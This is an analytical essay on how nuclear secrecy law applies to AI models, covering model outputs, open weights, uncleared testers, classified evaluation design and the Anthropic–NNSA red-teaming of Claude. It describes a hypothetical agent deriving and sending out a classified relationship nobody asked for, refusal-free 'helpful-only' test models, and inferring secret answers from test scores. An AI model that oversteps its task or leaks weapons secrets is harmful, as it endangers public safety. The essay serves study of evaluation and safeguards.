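Suppose a student asks a chatbot about warheads and the reply contains a correct detail that remains classified, though she has no idea whether it is true. Under the born-secret doctrine, the reply is Restricted Data as soon as it appears on her screen, and so is any copy in the developer's records. Yet probably nobody has committed a crime, because the student had no hostile intent and the developer had no reason to expect that this answer would be used to injure the country. If she posted the reply online out of curiosity, she would be communicating Restricted Data, but a prosecutor would still struggle to prove her state of mind. A secret could spread to several people this way, so the criminal law offers little protection against accidental disclosure by a model, and testing before release matters more.

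A wholly wrong AI-written answer is probably not Restricted Data, but many wrong answers contain something right, and the definition has no exception for a true statement surrounded by false ones. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, asked earlier versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for weapon designs, and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *AI Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reproduced some of the garbled results. Gemini's version of one historical design was much closer to reality than the others. Current models may do better, so these results show only what a wrong answer can look like.

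Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data would lead to absurd results. A list of every whole number from one to a thousand contains many secret values, but it doesn't tell the reader which ones they are. It would make sense to treat text as Restricted Data only if it gives the reader some reason to pick out the correct part. A model's answers might meet that standard if it kept giving the correct number, but not if it gave a different number each time. Whether a single answer is Restricted Data could then depend on how the model answers the same question on other occasions, which the person reading it would not know.

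Open weights, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. The Department of Energy defines classified matter as anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals classified information". The offence of communicating Restricted Data extends to any "instrument" or "appliance" that incorporates it. Weights could fit these words, particularly if the model had memorised a leaked detail and would repeat it on request, because they would then resemble a document in an unusual file format.

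A model that has memorised nothing but could work out the detail when asked is a different case. A competent physicist could perhaps do the same, and the doctrine does not classify the physicist, because it applies to information once somebody has produced it. Treating the ability to derive Restricted Data as Restricted Data would extend the doctrine considerably, and the same reasoning would cover a good physics library. In practice, it is hard to tell from a model's weights whether it has memorised a detail or would derive it, because researchers still understand little about how models work internally.

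Zhang and Henderson also suggest that if the developer can stop the model from revealing secrets, as it can with filters on a model it runs itself, perhaps only the outputs are born secret, not the model. This is sensible as policy but hard to reconcile with the Act. A document in a locked safe is still Restricted Data. A filter can keep information from getting out, which is relevant to whether the developer communicates it, but it doesn't change what the weights contain.

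Publishing weights cannot be undone, as Zhang and Henderson stress. Any secret in them would stay classified, although DOE will consider declassifying information if a disclosure is credible enough. If officials found a real secret in a popular open model, everyone who had downloaded the model would hold classified matter, and they would learn from a public order against the developer that the secret was worth looking for. Officials might well decide to say nothing. The publisher's liability would again depend largely on what it knew when it released the weights, so an untested release would, perversely, be easier to defend in court than one that followed an alarming test.

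Finally, suppose a company asks an autonomous research agent, a model that plans and carries out long tasks, to improve ordinary simulation software. The agent derives a classified relationship that nobody requested and saves it in a file. The file is Restricted Data if the relationship fits the definition. Nobody has communicated it yet, because the offence requires a human or corporate recipient and the agent has only written to a disk. If the agent then sends a customer a report containing the relationship, there is a recipient, but it is still doubtful that any person communicated the relationship knowingly.

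The First Amendment argument is also weaker here. Mark and Scher base protection for output mainly on the user's intent to express something, and think protection could depend on how much autonomy the model has. A user who wanted faster software did not mean to say anything about nuclear weapons. The user might still claim an interest in receiving the results, but that argument would rest only on the user's rights as a reader.

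Zhang and Henderson single out such agents as a priority for government testing because it is unclear when a synthesis becomes classified. One possible answer is to follow DOE's older practice for isotope separation, which left research open until it showed a reasonable potential for practical production. Officials could tell developers that an agent's work becomes sensitive at a stated level of practical detail, but they would have to describe that level without revealing the secret, which is easier for some subjects than others. Zhang and Henderson also wonder whether restricting information remains the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct secrets. They suggest that governments might do better to concentrate on later steps, which for nuclear weapons would presumably include guarding fissile material.

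### The uncleared tester

A responsible developer wants to find dangerous answers before its users do, but looking for them creates a legal problem for its staff. If an uncleared employee gets a model to reveal weapon details, the employee has created Restricted Data on an ordinary company computer. The employee may not know it, because a correct answer looks the same as a wrong answer stated confidently.

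The employee has probably not committed a crime by obtaining the answer. The Act's offence of acquiring Restricted Data requires hostile intent, and a safety tester has the opposite aim. The Act has no general offence of merely possessing Restricted Data. But the Espionage Act punishes the wilful retention of national defence information, and prosecutors used it against Jack Teixeira, who leaked military secrets in Discord chat rooms. No court seems to have considered whether it could apply to a chat transcript that a tester kept in good faith.

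Sharing the answer is riskier. The general offence of communicating Restricted Data requires an expectation of harm, which would be hard to prove against a tester who shows a transcript to a colleague so that the colleague can fix the model. A lesser offence in the U.S. Code has no such requirement, and it covers government insiders, including employees of any federal agency's contractors.

A developer that sells its model to a federal agency is a contractor, and the section does not expressly require the contract to involve nuclear matters. A tester who was looking for Restricted Data, thinks the model has produced some and forwards the transcript to an uncleared manager comes close to committing the offense. The penalty is only a fine, but a conviction could damage a career, and a company that depends on government work would have reason to avoid being convicted.

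The risk of prosecution is probably small. Mark and Scher report that prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are even rarer than other leak prosecutions, and that the government has preferred the Espionage Act when it had a choice. In 2008 it charged Ben-Ami Kadish with spying for Israel, although the roughly 150 documents he had shared included Restricted Data. A safety tester acting in good faith would be an unusual defendant. But a developer's lawyers have to advise on what the law allows, and they cannot promise that prosecutors will decline to bring a case.

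Storage is a more immediate problem than prosecution. DOE's 2018 rule requires a trained official to review anything that potentially contains Restricted Data, whether or not the person holding it believes it does. If existing guidance doesn't settle a document's status, the document needs at least the protection appropriate to Secret material until DOE decides. An ordinary company has neither the trained officials nor the computers for this. Its software also copies data automatically, so a suspect answer might reach backup systems, error reports and a shared channel before anyone considered whether it was classified. Deleting the copies would limit the spread, and would not in itself violate the Act's ban on destroying Restricted Data, which applies only when there is hostile intent. But it would also remove the evidence that engineers need to correct the model.

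The tester also cannot check the answer informally. DOE's rules forbid anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy or classification of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because confirmation can do more damage than the original disclosure. A private transcript is not open literature, but a cleared friend who confirmed its contents would still be giving classified information to someone not authorized to receive it.

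Anyone may write to the Director of the Office of Classification with a question about the rules. DOE says it will try to reply within 60 days and promises that nobody will face retribution for asking. A reply could settle some general points, such as whether DOE regards model output as privately generated information. Writing would not help with a particular model answer, because enclosing the transcript would put another copy of the possible secret in the ordinary mail. To find out whether the answer is correct, the developer needs cleared people to question the model in a classified environment.

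## Which parts of a nuclear-knowledge test must be secret

To test a model's nuclear knowledge, specialists write questions, judge the model's replies against reference answers, combine the judgements into a score, and advise the developer on what to fix. The reference answers about warhead design must stay in the classified environment. The other parts need more thought, because each can reveal an unpublished reference answer.

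| Part of the test | What publishing it could reveal | What could be unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which details weapon designers think important, or a secret contained in the wording | Questions on general science, and a broad description of the topics |
| Reference answers | The secrets themselves | Answers on subjects that DOE treats as open |
| Expert's judgement of a reply | That a particular reply is correct, or that a common belief is wrong | Judgements on open subjects |
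| Score | Little on its own, but more to a reader who knows the questions and can compare several scores | A broad result, such as pass or fail |
| Advice on what to fix | Where the sensitive detail lies | Advice to restrict a whole subject |

Under the Department of Energy's regulation, officials presume that basic physics and engineering, the general effects of nuclear weapons and most information on civilian reactors are unclassified. They presume that detailed weapon designs, even of retired weapons, and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. The department allows exceptions to both presumptions. It also tells classifiers to move Restricted Data into a separate addendum when they want the public to see as much as possible. Testers could write up an AI model in the same way, with a public report naming the model, the date and the general subjects, and a secret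 addendum containing the replies and judgements.

### Disclosure by confirmation

Suppose public sources give ten equally plausible values for some number. If a specialist who knows the secret confirms one of them, a reader goes from a one-in-ten guess to certainty. If the specialist rejects one, each of the others still has only a one-in-nine chance of being right. Nine rejections, though, reveal as much as one confirmation.

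How much a test reveals also depends on how much detail the testers report. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an AI model can guess the four-digit combination of its safe, one of 10,000 possibilities. An employee who knows the combination marks the guesses, and a thief can choose the guesses and see the marks.

If the employee marks which digits are right, the thief guesses 0000, then 1111, and so on up to 8888. After at most nine guesses he has the combination, though the employee never told him a digit, because any position that has not matched must be a 9. If the employee gives only the number of correct digits, the thief starts with 0000 and changes one digit at a time, watching whether the total rises or falls, and needs at most 33 guesses. If the employee says only whether the whole combination is right, the thief may need 9,999 guesses.

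A developer that knew the questions and submitted successive versions of a model could infer some of the correct answers, even if it meant no harm. It could put the questions to each version on its own computers and compare the changes in the answers with the changes in the score. Real models change many answers at once, so the inference would be much less exact than if only one answer changed at a time. Still, testers who want to publish precise scores should keep the questions secret or replace them each time, and testers who want to publish the questions should report results only in broad bands.

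An event can also provide confirmation. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs, testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was "that the thing went off". Burr (2003) cites this testimony in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* to argue that every later bomb programme has begun with the knowledge that a bomb is possible.

### The no-comment policy

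The Department of Energy's (DOE's) no-comment policy forbids confirming suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. DOE's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), a bulletin for people with access to classified information, defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate such information or confirm that it is secret or accurate. In August 2026, DOE still listed the bulletin on *Statutes, Regulations, and Directives for Classification Program*, a web page of current rules.

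Under the policy, a weapons scientist may read an unmarked article that contains a secret, save it and send it to a friend. The scientist may not underline the accurate paragraph, and a copy annotated that way needs its own classification review. Scientists may collect articles on uranium centrifuges, but they may not limit the collection to articles that contain classified information, because the selection would reveal which articles contain secrets. Even cleaning a computer after somebody has looked at a leaked document can be counterproductive, because it draws attention to the document.

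An official who answers nine questions and declines the tenth has revealed something about the tenth. DOE therefore suggests a standard reply, "We do not comment on this type of information", for any question about a classified subject. A lack of publications can also reveal secrecy. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a Russian expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals carried in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

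A specialist who grades a model's replies is making the kind of judgment that the policy forbids scientists to make about an article, so only cleared people can see the grades. Advice to the developer raises the same problem as a selective "no comment". If NNSA asked a company to block one answer, it would show the company where a secret was and confirm it, and users might later notice that the model discussed everything on a topic except one detail. Asking the company to block the whole topic would hide the detail better, but it would also keep students and reactor engineers from getting legitimate answers.

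The policy has exceptions. DOE may discuss classified information in the open literature when safety, public health or another concern makes it necessary. It may also tell someone who submitted a document for review the result. A developer that submitted a transcript might conceivably benefit from the second exception, but the reply would itself be informative. A false statement is probably not Restricted Data, so an official who calls a passage classified more or less confirms that something in it is true.

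### Combining unclassified facts

Classifiers distinguish two ways in which unclassified facts can become secret when combined. In an association, connecting a few facts, usually two, reveals something classified. For example, a material's nickname may be harmless on its own, but its link to a particular weapon may be classified. In a compilation, many unclassified items become sensitive through their selection, arrangement or completeness.

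Associations are easier to handle than compilations because the Department of Energy's (DOE) classification guides usually cover them, and trained classifiers can apply the guides themselves. Guides rarely cover compilations, and where no guide applies, only the Director of DOE's Office of Classification may decide that a compilation is Restricted Data. In a 2005 newsletter for classifiers, DOE gave an example close to an AI test. It said that a series of Freedom of Information Act requests that matched documents with questions and responses might be classified as a compilation.

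A list of 300 test questions could be classified as a compilation even if each question were harmless, because the complete list might show what specialists expect a weapon builder to find difficult. Since no single paragraph is the secret, classifiers never mark a compilation paragraph by paragraph, and officials could not make the list publishable by deleting sensitive lines. They would have to release a smaller sample, preferably one that did not reflect the priorities of the whole list. Many question lists would not be classified this way, because the combination has to add enough value to merit classification.

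### The Nth Country Experiment

Lawrence Livermore dealt with most of these problems in the 1960s, when it tested people. Its managers wanted to know whether a small country, the "Nth" to seek the bomb, could design one without secret information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents, the work began in spring 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

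Their task was to produce a credible design with a militarily significant yield. They could read anything unclassified and could ask laboratory staff to run calculations and experiments based on open techniques. Everything they designed would be Restricted Data, so the laboratory cleared them for weapons information but told them to avoid it.

A committee of specialists oversaw the work and communicated with the physicists only in writing. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that this was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Staff answered what the physicists asked and volunteered nothing. Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who introduced the later briefings, compared the staff to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road does go to Boston, without mentioning that the tourist is heading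 the other way. A hint from a specialist would have undermined the experiment by giving the physicists information that a real Nth country lacked.

The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, nearly half of which went into writing reports. The laboratory judged the experiment a success, but that finding is limited because the managers had excluded engineering, manufacturing and the production of nuclear material, and nobody built the device. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Two specialists, Eby and Germain, wrote a critique of the design, but the Nuclear Museum says heavy redaction makes their objections hard to identify.

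Accounts differ on when the physicists learned the result. Dobson and colleagues write that in April 1967 the laboratory told them to assume that a test had taken place, and gave them results. The committee held a party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". The National Security Archive, drawing on interviews from decades later, reports that Dobson and Selden did not learn whether the design would work until after their last briefing at Livermore. Frank then told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima explosion. Perhaps the 1967 results included only the measurements a real country would have taken at its own test, but the passage that would settle this remains secret.

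Dobson and Selden spent much of the intervening period presenting their work to cleared officials. Frank asked these audiences not to reveal or imply classified information in their questions, because the laboratory wanted to keep the two men in an "unclassified" state. The precaution may not have worked entirely. According to the Nuclear Museum, Dobson and Selden saw that civilian officials were stunned and scientists were unsurprised, and took these reactions as evidence that they had succeeded.

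Frank told the audiences that the laboratory had run the experiment using only unclassified sources and that it had succeeded, but that almost any further detail was secret. DOE released part of the summary report in 1995, including a rough estimate of $60 million for the plants to make the plutonium, but withheld the conclusions on how practical the design was. It also withheld the bibliography, although every publication in it was unclassified. Withholding it follows the reasoning behind the no-comment policy, since others could use a reading list from people who succeeded to learn which public sources to trust.

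Some of the deletions don't make sense. The National Security Archive points out that reviewers may have removed the physicists' choice of weapon type from the 1969 report, even though DOE had already released it in the earlier report. The Archive has appealed, but it finds it hard to fault the general decision to protect design information.

The experiment is a useful precedent for publishing a one-word result while keeping the questions, judgements and details secret. Other governments could still learn from that result that the open literature was enough for a few able physicists. A similar announcement about an AI model could do more harm, because anyone could question a model already on sale, while the physicists' notes were in a safe. A finding that a model had failed to produce anything of value would be much safer to publish, although it too would reveal something about the limits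 of public sources.

### Unclassified proxy tests

A developer or its contractors can avoid many of these restrictions by running tests that contain no secrets. These proxy tests measure something that should correlate with dangerous knowledge, such as skill in general nuclear physics. Ordinary staff can see every question and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

Some proxy tests measure a model's safeguards and need no secret answers. Anthropic tested a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations, on hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign, which it wrote using a list of warning signs from NNSA. The test measured whether the classifier recognised a dangerous subject, so Anthropic did not need to know whether a model's answers on that subject would have been correct. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms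 on the benign ones, and was right on 96.2 per cent of all prompts. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. Conversations about nuclear weapons are rare in ordinary use, so overall accuracy there could be quite different.

Proxy tests can also provide some evidence about derivation and uplift. A contractor could ask a model to use public material to reconstruct an unpublished industrial process that is unrelated to weapons and whose owner can check the answer. A developer could also compare how well engineers use ordinary simulation software with and without the model's help. Poor results would be fairly reassuring, but good results would be ambiguous because a model might be excellent at general engineering and still fail at the particular problems that make weapon design hard.

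Proxy tests leave recall almost entirely unmeasured, because uncleared staff do not know the secrets and so cannot write questions about them or mark the answers. For derivation, a proxy test can show that a model combines scattered facts well, but not whether the public facts about weapons are enough for it to reach a classified conclusion. For uplift, a proxy test can measure help with programming or literature searches, but not how much time that help would save in a real weapons programme.

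Retired weapons scientists hired to mark the answers would know which were right, but they could well break the law by confirming a classified detail to an uncleared client. Physicists who have never held a clearance can give their opinions more freely, but their opinions are less authoritative, so they reveal less and are less useful to the developer.

Cleared testers could make proxy tests more informative by running them on the same models they test in secret and checking whether the two sets of results are correlated. If the results were correlated across several models, a developer could use the proxy as an early warning between classified tests. The correlation might not hold for the next model, particularly if earlier models had only repeated public claims and the new one could work out which were true.

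## The Anthropic–NNSA tests from April 2024

Proxy tests cannot show whether a model has learned classified details, so someone with a security clearance eventually has to question the model directly. Anthropic arranged this with NNSA in 2024 and has since published several short accounts. These are useful but not impartial, because Anthropic was selling the same models to the government. NNSA officials have also commented publicly, mostly in general terms.

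### From Claude 3 Sonnet to later models

NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, a month after Anthropic released it. Sonnet was the middle of three sizes, and Anthropic was already selling its largest and most capable model, Claude 3 Opus. NNSA may have started with Sonnet because a smaller model needs less computing hardware.

The public learned of the tests in November 2024, when Anthropic described them to Axios. Anthropic and NNSA had planned to run the pilot through February 2025, which gave NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Axios first reported that they had extended the pilot to February, then corrected the story.

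Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public in June 2024, and NNSA expected to still be testing it in February 2025, so the pilot did not decide whether Anthropic could release a model. NNSA's findings could still influence the next model or the filters around the current one. By contrast, under the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, government testers would examine models before release.

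The government has supported part of this account. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official whom Axios quoted, called her agency's expertise "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". Her quoted words don't include a start date, model or classification level, so those details come only from Anthropic. There is no particular reason to doubt them, since NNSA supplied a statement for the same article and could easily have contradicted a false claim about a Top Secret project.

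Anthropic's claim to have been first deserves more caution. In November 2024 the company said it believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. When it later announced an event where laboratory scientists would try out its models, it stated as fact that in April 2024 it had become the first frontier developer to work with NNSA on such an evaluation. The earlier wording is easier to defend because a company doesn't know everything its rivals have done in secret.

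The tests continued beyond the pilot. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, posted on 19 March 2025, almost three weeks after the pilot's planned end, Anthropic wrote in the present tense about NNSA evaluating Claude in a classified environment. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that after "a year of NNSA staff red teaming" the partners had begun to design safeguards together, and that they were still working on the evaluations. If that year is counted from April 2024, the joint safeguards work began around April 2025.

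Anthropic did not say in either post which models NNSA had tested after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, days before the pilot was due to end. It wrote in March that the American and British AI safety institutes had tested that model, but it referred only to "Claude" when describing NNSA's work. The August post mentions "Claude models", which could refer to only Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

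Computing hardware may have limited which models NNSA could test. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to ensure that the government had the classified cloud and on-site computers needed for thorough evaluations. The request suggests that existing capacity fell short, although Anthropic sells AI to the government and would benefit from the spending.

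Intelligence agencies later ran into this problem. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarised a New York Times report, they did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, though Anthropic's Mythos model could run on older chips. If NNSA faced a similar shortage, its choice of models to test in secret would have depended partly on which ones its hardware could run, and the most capable models might have had to wait.

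### How the tests worked

NNSA's staff could not log in to Anthropic's website from a classified environment, so somebody had to install a copy of the model inside it. Anthropic worked with its existing partner Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. AWS has separate government regions for Secret and Top Secret work, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traced to a partnership that the intelligence community formed with Amazon in 2013. The tests therefore almost certainly ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud.

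The installed copy would have been a fixed version of the model. Anthropic's engineers presumably could not change it when a tester found a problem, or read the conversations remotely, as they can when investigating misuse of the public service. NNSA would have needed another copy to test a corrected model, which would make the process slower than tests on a developer's own computers, where staff can try a fix the same afternoon.

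The meaning of the results depends on which version of Claude NNSA received. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal can hide what the model knows. Anthropic therefore gave participants in some of its biology experiments a "helpful-only" version, which it had made less likely to refuse. If NNSA had only the commercial version, it learned mainly how well the refusals held up against a skilled and persistent questioner. With a helpful-only version, it could have learned what the model knew, and so what someone might get from it after stealing it and removing its refusals.

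Public descriptions don't make clear whether NNSA tested the commercial version of Claude, a helpful-only version, or both. Axios reported in 2024 that NNSA was checking whether people could abuse Claude and whether it shared dangerous information, which sounds like a test of the commercial version. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that NNSA was evaluating Claude for "knowledge relevant to nuclear and radiological risk", which a helpful-only version would reveal better.

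NNSA's own staff questioned the model. Anthropic said the government did the red teaming directly because information about nuclear weapons is uniquely sensitive. It also named DOE's national laboratories as partners in the evaluation, so laboratory scientists probably took part, either by questioning the model or by advising those who did. It is unclear from these accounts how many people were involved, how long they spent, or whether any of them had designed weapons.

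Anthropic told NNSA how it identified and reduced risks in other fields, and NNSA adapted the approach to nuclear weapons. Anthropic's biology work at the time included comparing Claude with human experts on sets of questions and having biodefence specialists ask it open-ended questions. Anthropic also ran small experiments in which some people planned an attack with Claude's help and others with only the internet. People with the newest model did somewhat better, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

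If NNSA adapted the experiments with people, it measured uplift in the strict sense. If it adapted only the specialist questioning, it would have learned much more about recall and derivation than about uplift. Anthropic repeatedly used the term "red teaming", which suggests mainly specialist questioning but can also cover other methods.

Anthropic has not said in these accounts who judged the answers. The judges must have had security clearances, and they were probably the NNSA and laboratory specialists who wrote the questions. An Anthropic employee with the right clearance could have joined them, but the company asked the White House in March 2025 to speed up clearances for people in the industry, which suggests that few of its staff had them.

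Anthropic did not publish the pilot's findings. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. It probably meant lessons about method, since it had no authority to release the classified findings. By August 2025, NNSA had given the company an unclassified list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build its classifier for nuclear conversations. Judgements on particular replies would have had to stay in the classified environment.

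The arrangement may have had a broader purpose than testing for danger. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, the partners had spent more than a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Anthropic wrote that the evaluation would show how language models might contribute to nuclear risks or help to address them. An agency considering a model for its own classified work wants to know whether the model is accurate and useful as well as whether it is dangerous, and the same session can test for both. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that all of the testing involved imitating a bomb-maker.

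### The 2026 cloud authorisation

On 30 June 2026, NNSA launched a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, also built with AWS, which it called the "first cloud environment to receive enterprise authorization" for such data (NNSA 2026). If no cloud could hold secret nuclear weapons data until 2026, it is unclear at first how NNSA tested Claude's nuclear knowledge in an Amazon cloud in 2024.

American classification has both levels and categories. The levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) reflect how much damage disclosure would do. The categories separate ordinary national security information from Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data. A Top Secret system may hold the most sensitive intelligence reports without being approved for Restricted Data, even at the lower Secret level. Anthropic described the 2024 environment only as Top Secret and did not specify its category.

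The word "enterprise" also narrows NNSA's claim. NNSA uses it for its whole network of laboratories, plants and sites, which the new cloud is meant to connect. MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* likewise described the authorisation as a way to streamline work across sites. The claim could therefore be true even if a single laboratory or project already had a more limited approval. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, an NNSA spokesperson similarly called the new system the first cloud with enterprise authorisation for "this type of classified data".

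At least three arrangements in 2024 would be consistent with the announcement.

| What the 2024 system could hold | What testers could have done | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret information, but no Restricted Data | Ask open questions and judge the replies from memory or on a separate computer | A correct reply about a warhead would itself be Restricted Data |
| Restricted Data, for this project or site only | Put classified details into questions and store reference answers beside the model | Officials would have needed to grant a special approval early in 2024 |
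| Intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes that officials had moved into the ordinary classification system | Compare replies with what the United States knows about other countries' weapons | The test would cover American designs poorly |

The difficulty in the first row is serious because the test was meant to find out whether Claude could produce such a reply. Officials who approved the system would have had to plan for this. They might have given the project a limited approval for Restricted Data, or they might have treated any correct answer as a security incident and cleaned up afterwards. The limited approval seems more likely, since it would be odd to build a test in which any correct answer broke the security rules. This is an inference from how the rules work, and no official has confirmed it in the 2026 announcements.

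Some evidence also suggests that NNSA lacked a good way to use Restricted Data in tests at the time. In October 2024, six months after the tests began, a presidential memorandum directed DOE to develop infrastructure that could use such data to test models. The instruction would have been odd if the Claude pilot already met this need, although officials may only have wanted to do the same thing on a larger scale.

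Without such infrastructure, testers could not have put Restricted Data on the system. They could have asked Claude about a classified subject and recognised a correct answer, but could not have included a secret in the question to see what Claude would do with it. This limit matters when assessing the risk from a state weapons programme, whose engineers would already know part of the answer and might want help with the rest. Testers also could not have stored a classified answer key beside the model and let software mark thousands of replies, so a specialist would have had to read each one.

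NNSA could have kept the answer key on a different system from the model. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, told an Amazon conference in June 2026 that the agency had been a leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years because it modelled thermonuclear detonations. Its laboratories therefore had computers suitable for Restricted Data long before they had a cloud for it. Specialists could have carried the model's replies to those computers under the rules for moving classified material.

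The 2026 announcement does not show whether the 2024 tests included Restricted Data. The new cloud might make later tests easier, because a model and a classified answer key could be on the same system and specialists at several sites could share the work. NNSA listed uses for the cloud including product development, simulation and data analysis, but did not list testing commercial models for nuclear risk. It plans to run its first projects there for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research.

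### Other developers and open-weight models

Several of Anthropic's competitors had arrangements with the government that would make similar tests possible. OpenAI's August 2024 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute covered national security risks, though Axios did not report whether these included nuclear weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

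Running a model on a classified network removes one of the main practical obstacles to classified testing of its nuclear knowledge. But these agreements cover general testing and military use, and they are not evidence that NNSA questioned any of these models about weapons. A system approved for military planning, like a Top Secret intelligence system, might also lack approval for Restricted Data.

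NNSA may have tested models other than Claude. DOE describes its role as leading the government's nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models in general, and NNSA, which keeps its results secret, may also keep secret which models it has tested. Anthropic had a reason to publicise its part, because cooperating with the government supports its reputation for caution. A developer with a worrying result might prefer to say nothing.

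The Frontier Model Forum's undated *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a joint effort by AI companies to agree on how models might contribute to nuclear and radiological harm, how to test for it and how to reduce it. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In August 2025, Anthropic promised to share its classifier method with the Forum so that others could copy it. The Forum's main example of harm is an attack on a site that handles nuclear or radiological material, which is closer to the unclassified workshops on civilian sites that the Forum funded than to NNSA's tests.

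Open-weight models are in some ways easier for the government to test. NNSA could download one, copy it into a classified environment and question it without asking the developer or telling anyone. Because it would have the weights, it could also retrain the model not to refuse. Testing a model that runs on modest hardware would cost little. Defence contractors were already adapting open models in 2024, when Scale AI built a model for military customers from Meta's Llama.

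Once people have downloaded a model, NNSA cannot ask the developer to block dangerous answers in their copies. Anthropic raised a related problem in its March 2025 submission, after testing DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model released earlier that year. It found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic did not report a nuclear test of R1, but it used the biological result to argue that the government should be able to assess any powerful model quickly, foreign or domestic, before or after its release.

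### Whether the tests were still running in late 2026

Public statements do not make clear whether NNSA was still testing Claude in October 2026. Anthropic last clearly confirmed the testing in a post in August 2025. When it later wrote about working with DOE on the Genesis Mission, it listed the nuclear classifier among "past projects" and expressed hope for new arrangements. The classifier was finished, so this listing does not show that the red teaming had ended.

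The main reason to think the tests may have stopped is President Trump's order of 27 February 2026, issued during a dispute over military use of Claude. He directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but also gave them six months to phase it out, a period that would have ended in late August. DOE had a lot to phase out, because Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory where nearly 10,000 people work, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

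An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", which appears to be the latest official statement relevant to the partnership. The spokesperson did not mention the tests, and the review could end in cancellation, an exemption or a new contract. Salem's article mentioned the classifier but did not report whether red teaming was still under way when the order came.

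The government did not apply the order uniformly. The Decoder reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved an arrangement to keep supplying Claude to the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence. In June an American official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in classified government systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. So at least some classified work with Anthropic was going on months after the order. Neither exception concerned nuclear weapons. Both met an immediate need of the agencies involved, and testing what Claude might tell a bomb-maker may not.

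One reasonable argument for exempting the tests is that a government needs to know whether products used by millions of people could help somebody build a bomb, even if it considers the supplier unreliable. It is not known whether officials accepted this argument. If Anthropic's cooperation ended, NNSA could have continued testing any copies of Claude it was allowed to keep, but these would have become more outdated with each public release. It could also have tested the current public models over the internet, but only with unclassified prompts and with Anthropic's safeguards in place.

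## Passing classified findings to uncleared safety staff

NNSA's findings make a commercial model safer only if somebody changes the model or its filters, and most of the engineers who could do that have no clearance. When testers find a flaw on an ordinary subject, they send the engineers a transcript. The engineers reproduce the problem, write training examples that teach the model to respond differently, and repeat the test to check the fix. If the flaw is a correct statement about a warhead, the transcript has to stay in the classified environment. Engineers who reproduced the reply, or wrote a training example containing it, would put the secret on company computers. They also could not tell whether a fix had worked.

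NNSA has the opposite problem. Its specialists can recognize a dangerous answer, but they cannot read what customers ask Claude because Anthropic has to protect its users' data. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that bridging this gap had been harder than the technical work.

### Ways of passing on a finding

The most direct solution is for the company to get security clearances for some of its own staff. When OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to supply its models to the national laboratories, it said that researchers with clearances would provide "careful and selective review of use cases and consultations on AI safety", according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Their role was to advise on how the laboratories used AI, not to receive red-team findings, but the arrangement shows that a developer can employ safety researchers who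 hold clearances.

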